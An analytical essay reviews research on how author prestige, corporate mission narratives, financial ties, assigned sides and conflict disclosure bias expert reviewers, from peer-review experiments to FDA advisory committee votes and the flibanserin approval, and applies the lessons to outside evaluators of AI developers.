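*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an author's prestige affects how experts review a paper. The experiment used a finance paper by two members of the research team, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career researcher at the same university and had 42. Another member of the team, who edited a finance journal, invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Some received a manuscript that named only Smith, others received one that named only Inoua, and the rest received one that named neither. Nobody had posted or presented the paper anywhere, so reviewers could not look up its authors.

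The cleanest comparison covers 313 reviewers who agreed to review the paper before they had seen any name.

| Author named on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65.3% | 24.8% | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| Nobody | 48.2% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 1.8% |
| Smith | 22.5% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 20.6% |

Huber and colleagues attribute the gap to a halo effect and consider friendship or flattery unlikely explanations. Few of the reviewers can have known Smith personally, and a kind report could not win his favour because he would not learn who wrote it. Smith's name also raised their ratings of separate parts of the paper, including whether the data supported the conclusions and whether the figures and tables were appropriate, so it affected how they read the evidence as well as their final recommendation. Highly cited reviewers were as susceptible as the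 rest.

The author's name also affected who agreed to review. In two further groups, the invitation named the author, and 38.5% of those who replied agreed to review Smith's paper, against 28.5% for Inoua's. Reviewers who knew Inoua's name when they accepted judged his paper less harshly than those who learned it later. Among them, the gap between his paper and the anonymous one was no longer statistically significant, while Smith's advantage persisted. Reviewers who volunteer to examine a celebrated AI developer may likewise differ from those who would volunteer for an obscure one, so comparing their verdicts could mislead in either direction.

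The experiment used a single paper, and few economists are more famous than a Nobel laureate. The paper was also borderline, since the reviewers who saw no name split almost evenly on whether to reject it. A clearly excellent or hopeless paper would have left less room for the name to matter.

Other experiments have found smaller and less consistent effects. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviews 52 randomised studies of peer review at working journals, conferences and funding agencies. In about 18 of them, only some reviewers could see who the authors were. He concludes that seeing the authors' identity changes reviews but does not make them uniformly kinder or harsher.

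An experiment at the *American Economic Review*, published in 1991, covered about 1,500 submissions. The journal accepted 14.1% of papers when referees saw the authors' names and 10.6% when they did not. The acceptance rate for authors from the five top-ranked departments hardly changed, although they should have lost the most from anonymity if prestige alone explained the gap. One possible reason is that referees recognised them anyway. Referees correctly guessed who wrote an anonymous paper about 46% of the time, and did especially well with famous authors.

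Prestige seems to help authors elsewhere. Henry reported in *Study: Peer Reviewers Swayed by Prestige* that Kanu Okike and colleagues gave reviewers for an orthopaedics journal a mock submission, and that more of them recommended publication when it appeared to come from distinguished authors. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* covers 71 computer science conferences and more than 21,000 papers. Researchers new to a conference had a smaller share of the papers where referees could see authors' names. This is only a correlation, since conferences that hide names may differ in other ways, but many AI reviewers come from computer science.

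A respected name may also make reviewers look less hard, but this is uncertain. In a 1990 trial at an American medical journal, each of 127 manuscripts went to one reviewer who saw the authors' names and one who did not. The editors, who did not know which reviews were which, gave those of anonymous manuscripts an average grade of 3.5 out of 5, against 3.1 for the others. The largest difference was in how well the reviewers had assessed the methods. The two groups made similar recommendations about publication. In the late 1990s the editors of the *British Medical Journal* planted eight errors in a paper and sent it to reviewers with and without names. Boudreau reports that hiding the names did not help reviewers find more of the errors, though it did make them less likely to recommend rejection. A count of known errors is a firmer measure than an editor's grade, so these trials give only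 weak support to the worry that a developer's reputation leads reviewers to test less thoroughly. But referees read a fixed document, whereas an AI reviewer has to decide which tests to run and when to stop, so she has more opportunities to save effort by trusting the developer.

### When a famous name is good evidence

A referee who is kinder to a laureate may be reasoning well, because people who have done good work before are probably more likely to do it again, and no referee can repeat every calculation. Boudreau points out that anonymity could make review less efficient if reviewers use the author's identity as information when a paper's quality is hard to judge. The experiments can't rule this out, because almost none of them has an independent measure of quality. A 2025 study by Timothy Pleskac and colleagues tried to link reviewers' scores to what later became of the submissions,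 but those outcomes are noisy.

*Nobel and novice* shows that Smith's name strongly influenced reviewers, but not how much it should have. Smith was one of the authors, so the reviewers who saw only Inoua's name were missing a relevant fact. Nobody knows whether the paper they reviewed deserved rejection, and the reviewers who saw Smith's name may have been closer to the truth than those who saw no name.

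A referee can legitimately treat an author's prestige as evidence that a paper is sound, but knowing the name while she reads may lead her to count that evidence twice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she reads a paper without knowing who wrote it and thinks it equally likely to be sound or unsound, odds of 1 to 1. She then learns that the author is a laureate, which is, say, three times as likely for a sound paper as for an unsound one. Her odds should rise to 3 to 1, a 75% chance that the paper is sound. But if she knows the name from the start, it may also make the data look more convincing. She might then reach 3 to 1 on what she believes is the text alone, multiply by three for the name, and end up at 9 to 1, or 90%.

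The higher ratings for Smith's data and figures look like this kind of double counting, since everything needed to judge a figure's layout is on the page. They don't prove it, because whether data support a conclusion can depend on steps that a paper leaves out, and a reader may sensibly trust an experienced author more to have done those steps properly.

The argument supports judging AI developers by their track records much more than by their mission narratives. Smith's reputation rests on decades of research that other economists have examined. A developer could earn a similar reputation if outsiders had repeatedly checked its risk reports and found them accurate. A mission narrative is easy to write, even for a careless developer. If 90% of careful developers and 80% of careless ones described their work as vital to humanity, a reviewer who initially saw a 50% chance that a developer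 was careful should raise that estimate to only about 53% after reading such a description. Fame for building the most capable models is also a poor guide, because skill at making a model powerful does not establish that its safeguards work.

### Good intentions and the quality of the product

Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in 1920 as a constant error in the ratings that people give one another. Later researchers found, for example, that people judge attractive strangers to be more intelligent and sociable. The effect tends to be stronger when the quality being judged is vague, as the safety of an AI system is, at least where no agreed test exists.

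Mission narratives encourage people to infer that a company with good motives makes good products. Chernev and Blair (2015) tested this inference in *Doing Well by Doing Good*. They first asked 44 senior managers whether a company's charitable donations could change how well consumers thought its products performed, and about 86% said no. In the first experiment, 56 people at an executive seminar tasted the same red wine and read the same description of the winery, but half also learned that it gave 10% of its revenue to the American Heart Association. Those who knew about the donations rated the taste at 5.07 on average on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.36 for the others.

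The effect appeared among people who said they knew little about wine but not among those who considered themselves knowledgeable. In *Nobel and novice*, by contrast, experienced referees were as susceptible as anyone. The difference may be that a connoisseur can taste whether a wine is good, while even an experienced referee can't directly perceive whether a paper is right. If so, an AI safety reviewer would be fairly resistant to the effect when scoring a test with clear answers and more susceptible when judging whether a whole safety argument holds together.

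This conclusion rests on only 56 people, who rated their own expertise. Chernev and Blair report a standardised effect of 0.49 with a standard error of 0.26, which misses the usual two-sided threshold for statistical significance, so their claim of significance presumably relies on a one-sided test. The difference between novices and experts also misses the two-sided threshold.

The later experiments were larger and found that the halo depends on the company's apparent motive. In one, 236 online participants judged from before-and-after photographs of a man's scalp how much hair a treatment had restored. Beforehand, the researchers had some of them think about companies that donate because it is right, and others about companies that donate for publicity. Hearing that the company behind the treatment gave to charity raised the first group's average rating from 4.70 to 5.08 out of 7, but made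 no significant difference in the second group.

In another experiment, 194 participants judged a tooth-whitening product from two pictures of teeth, one slightly lighter than the other. They rated the product 4.06 out of 7 when what they took to be an independent news report mentioned the maker's donations to UNICEF, and 3.32 when the report did not mention donations. The same information did not raise the rating when it appeared in the company's own advertisement.

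A mission narrative comes from the company, which makes it more like the advertisement. On this evidence, it should have little effect on a reviewer who regards it as self-serving, but a reviewer who believes it, or hears it from an independent admirer, may judge the product more favorably. The dispute over whether Anthropic means what it says may therefore influence how reviewers rate its models. However, these participants were all consumers or executives, and none faced a penalty for being wrong.

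The closest evidence about public officials comes from prosecutors. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act forbids American companies to bribe foreign officials, and companies accused under it nearly always negotiate a settlement with the Justice Department, and often with the Securities and Exchange Commission too. *Crime, Punishment and the Value of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong, Kubik and colleagues, 2019) compared the fines in 131 such cases from 1989 to 2016 with each company's score for social responsibility, as rated by a commercial research firm and adjusted for industry. After controlling for revenue from the bribes, a score one point higher was associated with a fine about 30% lower, a reduction of $6.6 million on an average fine of $22 million.

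More responsible companies may simply have committed less serious bribery. Hong and colleagues tried to address this by using the length of the legal code in each company's home state, adjusted for population. Companies in states with longer codes by this measure tend to score higher on responsibility, but a state's legal code should have little influence on what a foreign subsidiary does. With this method they estimated a 65% reduction, but they read a coefficient on a logarithmic scale as a percentage. The exact conversion gives about 48%, or about 36% in another version of their model.

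Even the lower figures depend on the assumption that states with long legal codes do not differ in other ways that affect fines. But these states have higher earnings, pay their judges more and are less likely to be in the South. When the researchers allowed for these differences, the estimate stayed large but became less precise. They also had to estimate the revenue from bribery in 48 of the 131 cases, because the case files did not give it.

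Prosecutors may give a well-regarded company the benefit of the doubt, which would be a halo effect among experienced officials. They may also expect a jury to do so, and accept a smaller fine to avoid a trial they might lose. Hong and colleagues consider both explanations plausible and can't separate them. If fear of losing at trial is the main reason, prosecutors can be lenient without thinking any better of the company themselves. Similarly, an AI regulator that expected to lose in court against a popular developer could approve a model that its own staff still considered dangerous.

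## Financial ties, drug panel votes and the psychology of conflicts of interest

A mission narrative, like a financial tie, can give a reviewer a reason to want a company to succeed. Financial ties are easier to study because they leave records. The FDA asks its outside advisers to report their ties to drug companies, and its meeting transcripts show how each adviser voted. Researchers have used these records to test whether experts with a stake in a company judge its products more favorably. AI evaluators rarely vote, so nobody can run the same test on them.

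### How an advisory committee works

The FDA has about 30 advisory committees. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, describes how the committees work. The two that consider opioids, for example, each have 11 core voting members. Most are specialists in fields such as anaesthesia, epidemiology or statistics, and one on each committee represents consumers. They serve terms of up to four years, and the FDA adds temporary members when a topic requires other expertise. A committee may also include a non-voting representative of the drug industry. In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner said the agency would remove these representatives wherever the law allowed.

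At a typical meeting, the sponsor's employees and consultants present its case. FDA staff present their own analysis, invited experts may speak, and members of the public get time to comment. The committee then discusses the evidence and often votes on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks.

An advisory committee's vote doesn't bind the FDA, but the agency usually follows it. Khan, Elsolh and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration Gastrointestinal Drug*, followed 34 proposals that one committee considered between 1998 and 2018. The FDA approved 22 of the 23 that the committee recommended and three of the 11 that it did not, with two of those three approved for a modified use.

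The sponsor and the FDA normally write separate briefing documents, so panel members can see where the two disagree. In *Testimony of Peter Lurie, MD, MPH*, Lurie (2024), a former FDA official who now runs a consumer group, objected that the agency had begun to write some of them jointly with companies. He pointed out that possible disagreement over the data is one reason to hold a panel meeting. The same concern applies when an AI company and its outside evaluator agree on a text before anyone else reads it.

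Before each meeting, members fill in a confidential form listing investments, jobs, consulting work, grants and other interests connected with the topic, including those of their spouses and dependent children. If FDA staff find a conflict of interest, they can exclude the member from the meeting or grant a waiver that lets her take part. To grant a waiver, the agency must conclude that the interest is too small to affect her work or that the committee's need for her expertise outweighs the conflict. It must publish the waiver at least 15 days before the meeting. In January 2025, for example, a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms took part in a meeting on an injection for leg pain.

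The FDA has a similar process for personal relationships that might make a member look partial, but it does not tell the public when it lets a member with such a relationship take part. The form does not cover beliefs, so a member who believes that a company is about to transform medicine has nothing to declare unless she also has a financial interest or a relationship with someone involved.

### Three studies of the votes

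*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined all 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one member reported a financial tie to a company that the outcome could affect. Across the 76 meetings where votes on specific drugs could be analysed, the study found no relationship between the share of members with ties and the result.

They then compared members who sat at the same meeting and saw the same evidence. This required a split vote and at least one member with a financial tie. Only 23 meetings met both conditions, and in only 11 of those did a member have a tie to the sponsor. They expressed the difference as a relative risk, which is the probability that a member with a tie votes for the drug divided by the probability that a member without one does. A value of 1.20 means that members with ties were 20% more likely to vote for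 it.

The FDA commissioned a larger study from a consultancy, Eastern Research Group. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) repeated the earlier analysis with added data from later years and from the committees for medical devices and biological products such as vaccines. It had usable votes from 172 meetings, including 74 from the earlier study.

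| Type of tie | Lurie and colleagues: relative risk (95% confidence interval) | Ackerley and colleagues: relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| To the sponsor | 0.74 (0.39–1.39) | 0.85 (0.66–1.10) |
| To a competitor | 1.20 (1.12–1.28) | 1.13 (0.98–1.29) |
| To either | 1.10 (1.03–1.17) | 1.07 (0.95–1.21) |

Members with ties to the sponsor were slightly less likely to support its drug, though chance could explain the difference. Members with ties to a competitor were more likely to support the sponsor's drug. In the larger study, the relative risk for competitor ties was no longer statistically significant, but a simulation gave the result some support. If members with competitor ties had voted like their untied colleagues at the same meetings, they would have been expected to cast about 82.5 favourable votes. They cast 95, just outside the range that chance would normally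 produce.

The FDA saw this as good news. A company usually loses when a rival's drug reaches the market, so these members had voted against their own financial interests. Ackerley and colleagues accepted that reasoning and concluded they had no evidence that members favoured the companies that paid them. Lurie's team had suggested instead that a tie to any drug company may reflect a generally favourable attitude to the industry. That would be more worrying for AI, because an evaluator who once worked for one AI company has no financial reason to go easy on another, but may have come to share the industry's view that its work is vital and urgent.

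Both teams recounted the votes without the members who had financial ties. In the 2006 study, this made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight. These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because most votes favoured the drug, and removing almost any members from a lopsided vote shrinks the margin. The recount changed no results in the 2006 study and seven of 139 in the second. Six of those seven involved an even split before or after the recount, and they were evenly divided between changes in the drug's favour and changes against it. The seventh was a 9–6 vote in favour of a vaccine, which would have become a vote against.

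In the third and much larger study, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) analysed 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast on 1,168 questions between 1997 and 2011. She separated members with ties only to the sponsor from members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors. The earlier studies had counted people with both kinds of tie in both categories, which could have hidden an effect of loyalty to a single company.

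Her results are odds ratios, meaning the odds of a favourable vote among members with ties divided by the odds among members with none. The odds are the probability of voting for the sponsor divided by the probability of voting against.

| Members' financial ties | Odds ratio for a vote in the sponsor's favour | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 |
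| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 |

If a member without financial ties has a 65% chance of voting for a drug, an odds ratio of 1.49 raises that chance to about 73%, and a ratio of 4.97 raises it to about 90%. Genevieve Kanter (formerly Pham-Kanter) later described the overall effect of a tie to the sponsor as about ten percentage points, according to AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*. An effect of that size could easily decide a close vote but would rarely change the outcome of a lopsided one.

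### Why one client may matter more than several

The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016), the journal's press release on the study it published, reports that members who owned a stake in only the sponsor, or were paid speakers for only the sponsor, also tended to vote more favourably. Members who received speaking fees or other honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely than members without financial ties to vote for the sponsor.

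This pattern could have several causes. A member with ties to rival companies gains from one and loses from another when a drug succeeds, so her financial interests partly cancel out. She also depends less on any single client. She may have several clients because she is a leading expert, and leading experts may be harder to impress. She has also heard several companies argue that their own drug is the best, which should make her more sceptical of each. A member who advises only the sponsor may have spent years hearing one company's account of the evidence, and may even have helped to shape it.

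The data can't distinguish between these reasons, and the difference itself is uncertain. Although 1.49 is statistically significant and 1.16 is not, the p-values imply that the 95% confidence interval around 1.16 is roughly 0.8 to 1.8, which includes 1.49. Members with several ties may therefore be just as partial as members with one. The advisory board odds ratio is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 15 by the same calculation.

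Ties to competing AI developers would balance an evaluator's financial interests better than her beliefs. An evaluator with contracts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google has little financial reason to favour one of them. But if all three tell her that advanced AI will cure diseases and that a delay would let a less careful rival win, their narratives reinforce each other. She may become more sceptical that any one company is uniquely responsible while growing more convinced that the technology is urgent.

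Later research has not settled whether financial ties affect votes. Khan and colleagues found no association in 476 votes on stomach and bowel drugs, with an odds ratio of 1.18 for a tie to the sponsor. But only 33 of the votes came from members with such a tie, and Pham-Kanter's estimate falls well within the confidence interval of 0.56 to 2.39. Lurie and other FDA staff studied members whom the agency had allowed to take part despite the appearance of a conflict, and also found no association. Lurie called the result reassuring but said the study "was not highly powered," meaning it could have missed a real effect. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies of conflicts on the committees and judged the evidence about members' votes to be mixed.

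### Whether the tie or the opinion came first

An association between ties and votes does not prove that the ties changed anyone's mind. Suppose 65 of 100 experts would vote for a drug on the evidence alone. If the company chooses its ten advisers from those 65, all ten will vote for the drug, compared with 55 of the other 90, even if the appointments influence nobody. Companies have good reason to choose experts who already favor the drug, since a convinced expert makes a better speaker and adviser. Experts can also choose companies whose drugs they believe in. Such selection could account for much of the advisory board result.

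The FDA's screening works in the opposite direction. In his 2024 testimony, Lurie noted that the agency recuses more members for conflicts than it grants waivers to, and that the recused members probably have the more serious conflicts. He said that looking only at the waivers is like "evaluating the effectiveness of a sieve by the items that slipped through." He meant this as a defence of the FDA, but it also means that the voting studies cover mostly the milder ties and can't show how a member with a large stake in the sponsor would have voted.

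Cooper and Riskind (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a weak link between financial ties and votes for approval when they used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but a link in the opposite direction when they used a broader one. Members' characteristics, such as expertise, predicted votes better than conflicts under either definition. They also found that after a 2007 law made it harder for members with conflicts to take part, the average expertise of committees fell sharply and votes for approval became more common. Other things may have changed in those years, but a panel without financial ties is evidently not always stricter. A rule that barred everyone with ties to AI companies could also reduce reviewers' expertise, because many of the people who know how to test advanced models learned to do so at those companies or under contract to them.

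The right remedy depends largely on whether financial ties cause favourable opinions or merely reveal them. If a consulting contract changes how an expert reads the data, cancelling the contract should help, but if it only shows that she already admired the company, cancelling it removes the visible sign of her admiration without changing her opinion. AI companies attract many staff and contractors through their missions, so these people's ties may also largely reflect beliefs they already held. An evaluator who gives up her shares in a developer may believe in it as firmly as before.

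### How the FDA manages conflicts today

GAO examined the 17 meetings the opioid committees held between June 2018 and May 2025. The FDA issued 496 invitations to members for these meetings. Conflicts of interest led to 15 recusals, some at the member's own request. The FDA granted one waiver, and seven times it let a member take part despite the appearance of a conflict.

The FDA's other drug committees had more conflicts. Their 2,566 invitations from June 2018 to September 2024 resulted in 123 recusals and 51 waivers. The cancer drug committee accounted for 57 of the recusals and 24 of the waivers. Even so, waivers are now rare. Between 2001 and 2004, members reported a financial tie in 28% of their appearances at drug committee meetings, although that figure includes ties too small to need a waiver. The contrast suggests that a regulator can find experts with few financial conflicts, at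 least in a field as large as medicine.

People outside the FDA can't easily tell how it decides which conflicts matter. It used to publish a step-by-step procedure. One question in the 2008 version was whether the combined financial interests of a panel member and her family came to $50,000 or less. The agency withdrew the document in 2019 to update it but had not published a replacement by March 2026, more than 13 years after Congress required new guidance. GAO recommended that the FDA set a date for the guidance, publish its current method in the meantime, and explain how it vets guest speakers. The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, agreed.

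The FDA also relies on members to report their own interests. Officials told GAO that they do not check other sources because they consider them unreliable or not directly relevant. Members who leave out relevant interests can face criminal penalties, but honest members can forget an interest or fail to see why it is relevant.

The disclosure form cannot cover payments that come later. An investigation by the journal Science found that payments or research support from drug companies were widespread after the meetings among doctors who had advised the FDA on 28 drugs between 2008 and 2014. A member may not expect such a reward when she votes, and a company may simply be hiring the best-known experts. But a reviewer who hopes to work for a company has a reason to stay on good terms with it and nothing to declare yet. The same is true of an AI evaluator who would like a job at a leading developer.

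Patient and consumer representatives also receive less scrutiny than other panel members. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the FDA has paid less attention to these representatives' ties to advocacy groups that drug companies help to fund. Such ties are indirect, as would be those of an AI evaluator whose employer depends on a donor with shares in a developer.

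### Learning which side you are on

Experimenters can remove the selection problem by assigning people to sides at random. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues did this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Pairs of students read the file of a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One student in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other played the driver. Before negotiating a settlement, each student privately predicted what a judge who had read the same file would award, with a small bonus for a close guess.

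Half of the pairs learned their roles before they read the file. In those pairs, the students playing the motorcyclist predicted awards about $18,600 higher on average than the students playing the driver did, and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. Among the pairs that learned their roles only after reading, the predictions were about $6,900 apart, and 6% of the pairs failed to settle.

The students had no reason to exaggerate in a private prediction, since a biased guess could only cost them the bonus. The difference between the two groups suggests that much of the bias arose while they were reading. A student who already knows she represents the motorcyclist notices and remembers the driver's mistakes, and by the end she sincerely believes the file favours her. This implies that a reviewer who means to be fair may be too late if she resolves to be objective only when she writes her conclusions.

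Knowing about the bias may not help much either. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Babcock and Loewenstein describe an experiment in which they explained the bias to participants before the negotiation. The explanation did not bring the two sides' predictions closer together. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but did not correct their own estimates. A 2001 survey of medical residents found a similar pattern. In that survey, 61% said that drug companies' promotions and gifts did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% believed this of other doctors.

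In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman studied a role closer to that of an AI reviewer, who, unlike a litigant, is not asked to win anything. Participants read about a fictional company that was for sale and played the buyer, the seller, or an auditor working for one of them. The auditors privately estimated what impartial experts would say the company was worth, and they earned more if they were accurate.

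The sellers' auditors still gave higher estimates than the buyers' auditors, although neither group had a real client, a career at stake or any hope of repeat business. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, put the gap at about 30%. The auditors' public reports were skewed in the same direction as their private estimates, which suggests that they believed what they reported. A reviewer can therefore mislead her readers even when she reports her judgment honestly, because that judgment has already shifted.

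Most of these participants were not professionals, and experience might protect people from bias. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues tested this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same files on sexual offenders, and randomly assigned each one to believe that either the prosecution or the defence had hired them. Each expert met briefly with a lawyer for that side, then scored the offenders on two standard scales.

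Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give the same offenders higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The effect was larger on a checklist of psychopathic traits, where experts must judge things like whether an offender feels remorse, than on the other scale, which relies mostly on facts such as age and previous convictions. On the checklist, the gap in one case was 0.85 standard deviations, so the average prosecution score was higher than about 80% of defence scores.

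Of these experiments, this one applies best to AI. The experts were trained professionals doing their usual work for pay, and they were told to score the files, not to help a client. As with the halo effect, the bias was larger where ratings depended more on judgment. AI evaluators may be at greater risk than the forensic experts, who worked from published scoring manuals that AI evaluators usually lack. But court cases have two sides, and an expert may feel that it is her client's turn to be heard. A reviewer who sees herself as working for the public might resist the bias better, though nobody has tested this with AI evaluators.

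In all three experiments, people favored a side they had been randomly assigned, after minutes or hours of contact and without a noble cause to support. An evaluator who has spent months among a developer's staff, and who agrees that their work could save lives, has stronger reasons to identify with them, so her judgment may shift further. But a strong sense of the stakes might also make her more careful. The experiments show that bias can arise without greed or dishonesty, but not how large it would be in her case.

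### Whether disclosure helps

Most institutions respond to conflicts of interest by requiring people to disclose them. This assumes that readers can then discount the advice and that advisers will behave better when they know others are watching. Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested both assumptions in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants estimated the value of jars of coins they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each participant received a suggestion from an adviser who had looked more closely.

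When the advisers earned more for accurate estimates, they suggested about $16 on average. When they earned more for high estimates, they suggested about $20 if the estimators did not know about the incentive and about $24 if the advisers had to disclose it. The estimators discounted the advice after disclosure, but too little to offset the extra exaggeration, so their estimates were worse than they would have been without disclosure.

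The researchers offered two explanations. An adviser who expects others to discount her advice may exaggerate to compensate. She may also feel that she has done her duty by giving fair warning, and so feel freer to follow her own interests. The second is the greater danger for someone who means to be fair, because declaring a conflict can feel like dealing with it. An AI evaluator who states on the first page that the developer paid for her work may check her own reasoning less strictly.

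Later studies upheld the result in some settings but not in all. The same team found it again in 2011 with a different estimating task. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in 2013 that disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives the advice. People trusted an adviser less after she disclosed a conflict, yet felt more obliged to follow her recommendation, because refusing would imply that she was corrupt. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from a third party or when people could decide in private. But Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters ran a similar experiment, also published in 2013, and found that disclosure neither hurt nor helped.

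Disclosure can improve advice when advisers are able to avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein reported in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that advisers who would have to disclose a conflict more often turned down the incentive that created it, and so gave less biased advice. In 2002 the FDA began to require more detailed disclosure at meetings about specific drugs. Lurie and colleagues found that panel members soon complied almost completely, but that the rule had little effect on how many had conflicts or how often the FDA recused them.

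Readers may ignore disclosures. In a trial published in 2019, Leslie John, Loewenstein and colleagues worked with an emergency medicine journal to randomly give some peer reviewers the authors' conflict-of-interest statements and withhold them from others. The statements made no detectable difference to the reviewers' ratings, even though the reviewers were experts whose task was to find faults in the papers. A regulator who reads that a developer paid for a safety evaluation faces the same difficulty as those reviewers, because the disclosure gives her a reason to discount the findings but no way to tell by how much.

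## Urgent need and moral causes in drug approval

Drug companies and their allies often present the FDA's advisory committees with a moral cause as well as data. Patients describe what a disease has done to them, advocates accuse the agency of neglecting a group of people, and both ask for a quick decision. These appeals are more like a developer's mission narrative than consulting fees are, because they give reviewers reasons to care about the product and to hurry.

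The committees hear most of them in a session open to the public. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, read the minutes and transcripts of 161 meetings from 2015 to 2023 on new drugs or new uses for existing ones. According to Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory*, 96% of the meetings had public speakers, who gave 1,481 testimonies. Patients and their families gave 48% of these, clinicians 21%, public health advocates 13% and patient advocates 10%.

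HealthDay reported that 82% of speakers supported approval, 11% opposed it and 7% took no side. Among patients and relatives with experience of the drug, often through a clinical trial, 99% were in favour. Public health advocates, who came from organisations that do not represent a particular disease, were the only group that mostly withheld support. The group was small, but 72% of its testimonies did not back the drug, and these made up about half of all opposed or neutral testimony.

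About 43% of speakers disclosed a conflict of interest, and they were 11% more likely to support the drug than those who disclosed none. Gentilini and colleagues found larger differences in earlier research, with odds ratios between 3.0 and 6.1. The true share with conflicts may be higher, because the FDA encourages but does not require disclosure.

For patients and families, the tie to the sponsor was usually a travel payment. Leah Rand, who led the study, says in Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug-approval hearings?* (2025) that most patients can't afford to come to suburban Maryland on a weekday, so the sponsor flies them in. A plane ticket probably doesn't change what a patient says, but the sponsor can choose whose ticket to buy. Rand asks why the panels hear so little from people for whom the side effects outweighed a small chance of benefit.

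The study did not measure whether the speakers changed any votes. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier analysis of 376 meetings that found no link between how favourable the speakers were and whether the FDA departed from its panel's advice. This is only partly reassuring, because the panel and the agency would still agree if moving testimony had swayed both. Individual cases show more closely who gave way and who did not, though they can't prove why.

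### Flibanserin and "Even the Score"

Boehringer Ingelheim developed flibanserin as an antidepressant, but it failed. The company then tested it on women distressed by a lack of sexual desire. In 2010, an advisory committee voted unanimously against the drug, and the FDA rejected it. Sprout Pharmaceuticals, a small company, bought the drug and reapplied, but the FDA rejected it again in 2013.

The next year a campaign called Even the Score accused the FDA of treating women unfairly. Its slogan was that men had 26 approved treatments for sexual dysfunction and women had none. The campaign's chair, Susan Scanlan, had spent her career on inequality between the sexes. In *Evening the score on sex drugs* (Moynihan, 2014), she said that Sprout had approached her before the 2013 rejection and that she sincerely believed women were not getting a fair deal. She also called herself "an ignoramus when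 it comes to chemical issues" and said she had relied on advisers. Nearly all of them had financial ties to drug companies.

The slogan was wrong. The FDA had approved five drugs for male sexual dysfunction, according to BioPharma Dive, a trade publication. The Hastings Center's *The Score is Even*, an essay by critics of the drug, puts the score at about 8 to 3 and adds that no approved drug raises men's libido. The campaign's website also repeated a claim that 43% of women have a sexual dysfunction. The figure came from a survey that counted any woman who reported one of seven problems, such as anxiety about sex, for several months in the past year.

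A new panel reviewed flibanserin in June 2015. Women taking the drug had reported between 0.5 and 1 more satisfying sexual event a month than women taking a placebo. It could cause low blood pressure and fainting, especially with alcohol, and Sprout had studied that combination in just 25 people, most of them men. *FDA panel backs female libido pill, under safety conditions* (Perrone, 2015) reports that more than 30 members of the public urged approval. One said, "I want to want my husband, it is that simple." The panel voted 18–6 in favour, provided that Sprout managed the risks, and the FDA approved the drug that August.

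BioCentury's *FDA panel backs flibanserin approval with risk-mitigating plans* reports that some members who voted yes said the lack of any approved treatment had influenced them. This was a proper consideration, since a drug does more good where nothing else is available, and a larger benefit can justify more risk. But the benefit also depends on how many women have the condition and whether it is an illness at all. The American Psychiatric Association had already replaced the diagnosis in its manual with a stricter one. On these questions, the campaign gave the panel an unreliable number and left it with a strong sense of injustice.

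Other things had also changed since 2010. FDA officials later said they had convincing evidence of a modest effect and reassuring new data on how women would use the drug, according to The Hospitalist's *FDA sheds light on flibanserin approval*. In a rebuttal to critics, ISSWSH (2016), a society of specialists in women's sexual health, argued that the drug's trial database was unusually large and that calling the science weak was unfounded. Reversals are also fairly common when a company reapplies. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, found eight drugs on which a panel voted twice between 2010 and 2021. Six of them, including flibanserin, lost the first vote and won the second.

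The campaign may have affected what the panel discussed more than how it voted. The new evidence included a questionnaire that asked women to recall their desire over the past month, and it was not clear that this was a good measure. Three panel members later wrote about this problem in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. According to The Conversation's *The drug flibanserin is approved for the treatment of low sexual desire*, the committee's discussions had not focused on this problem.

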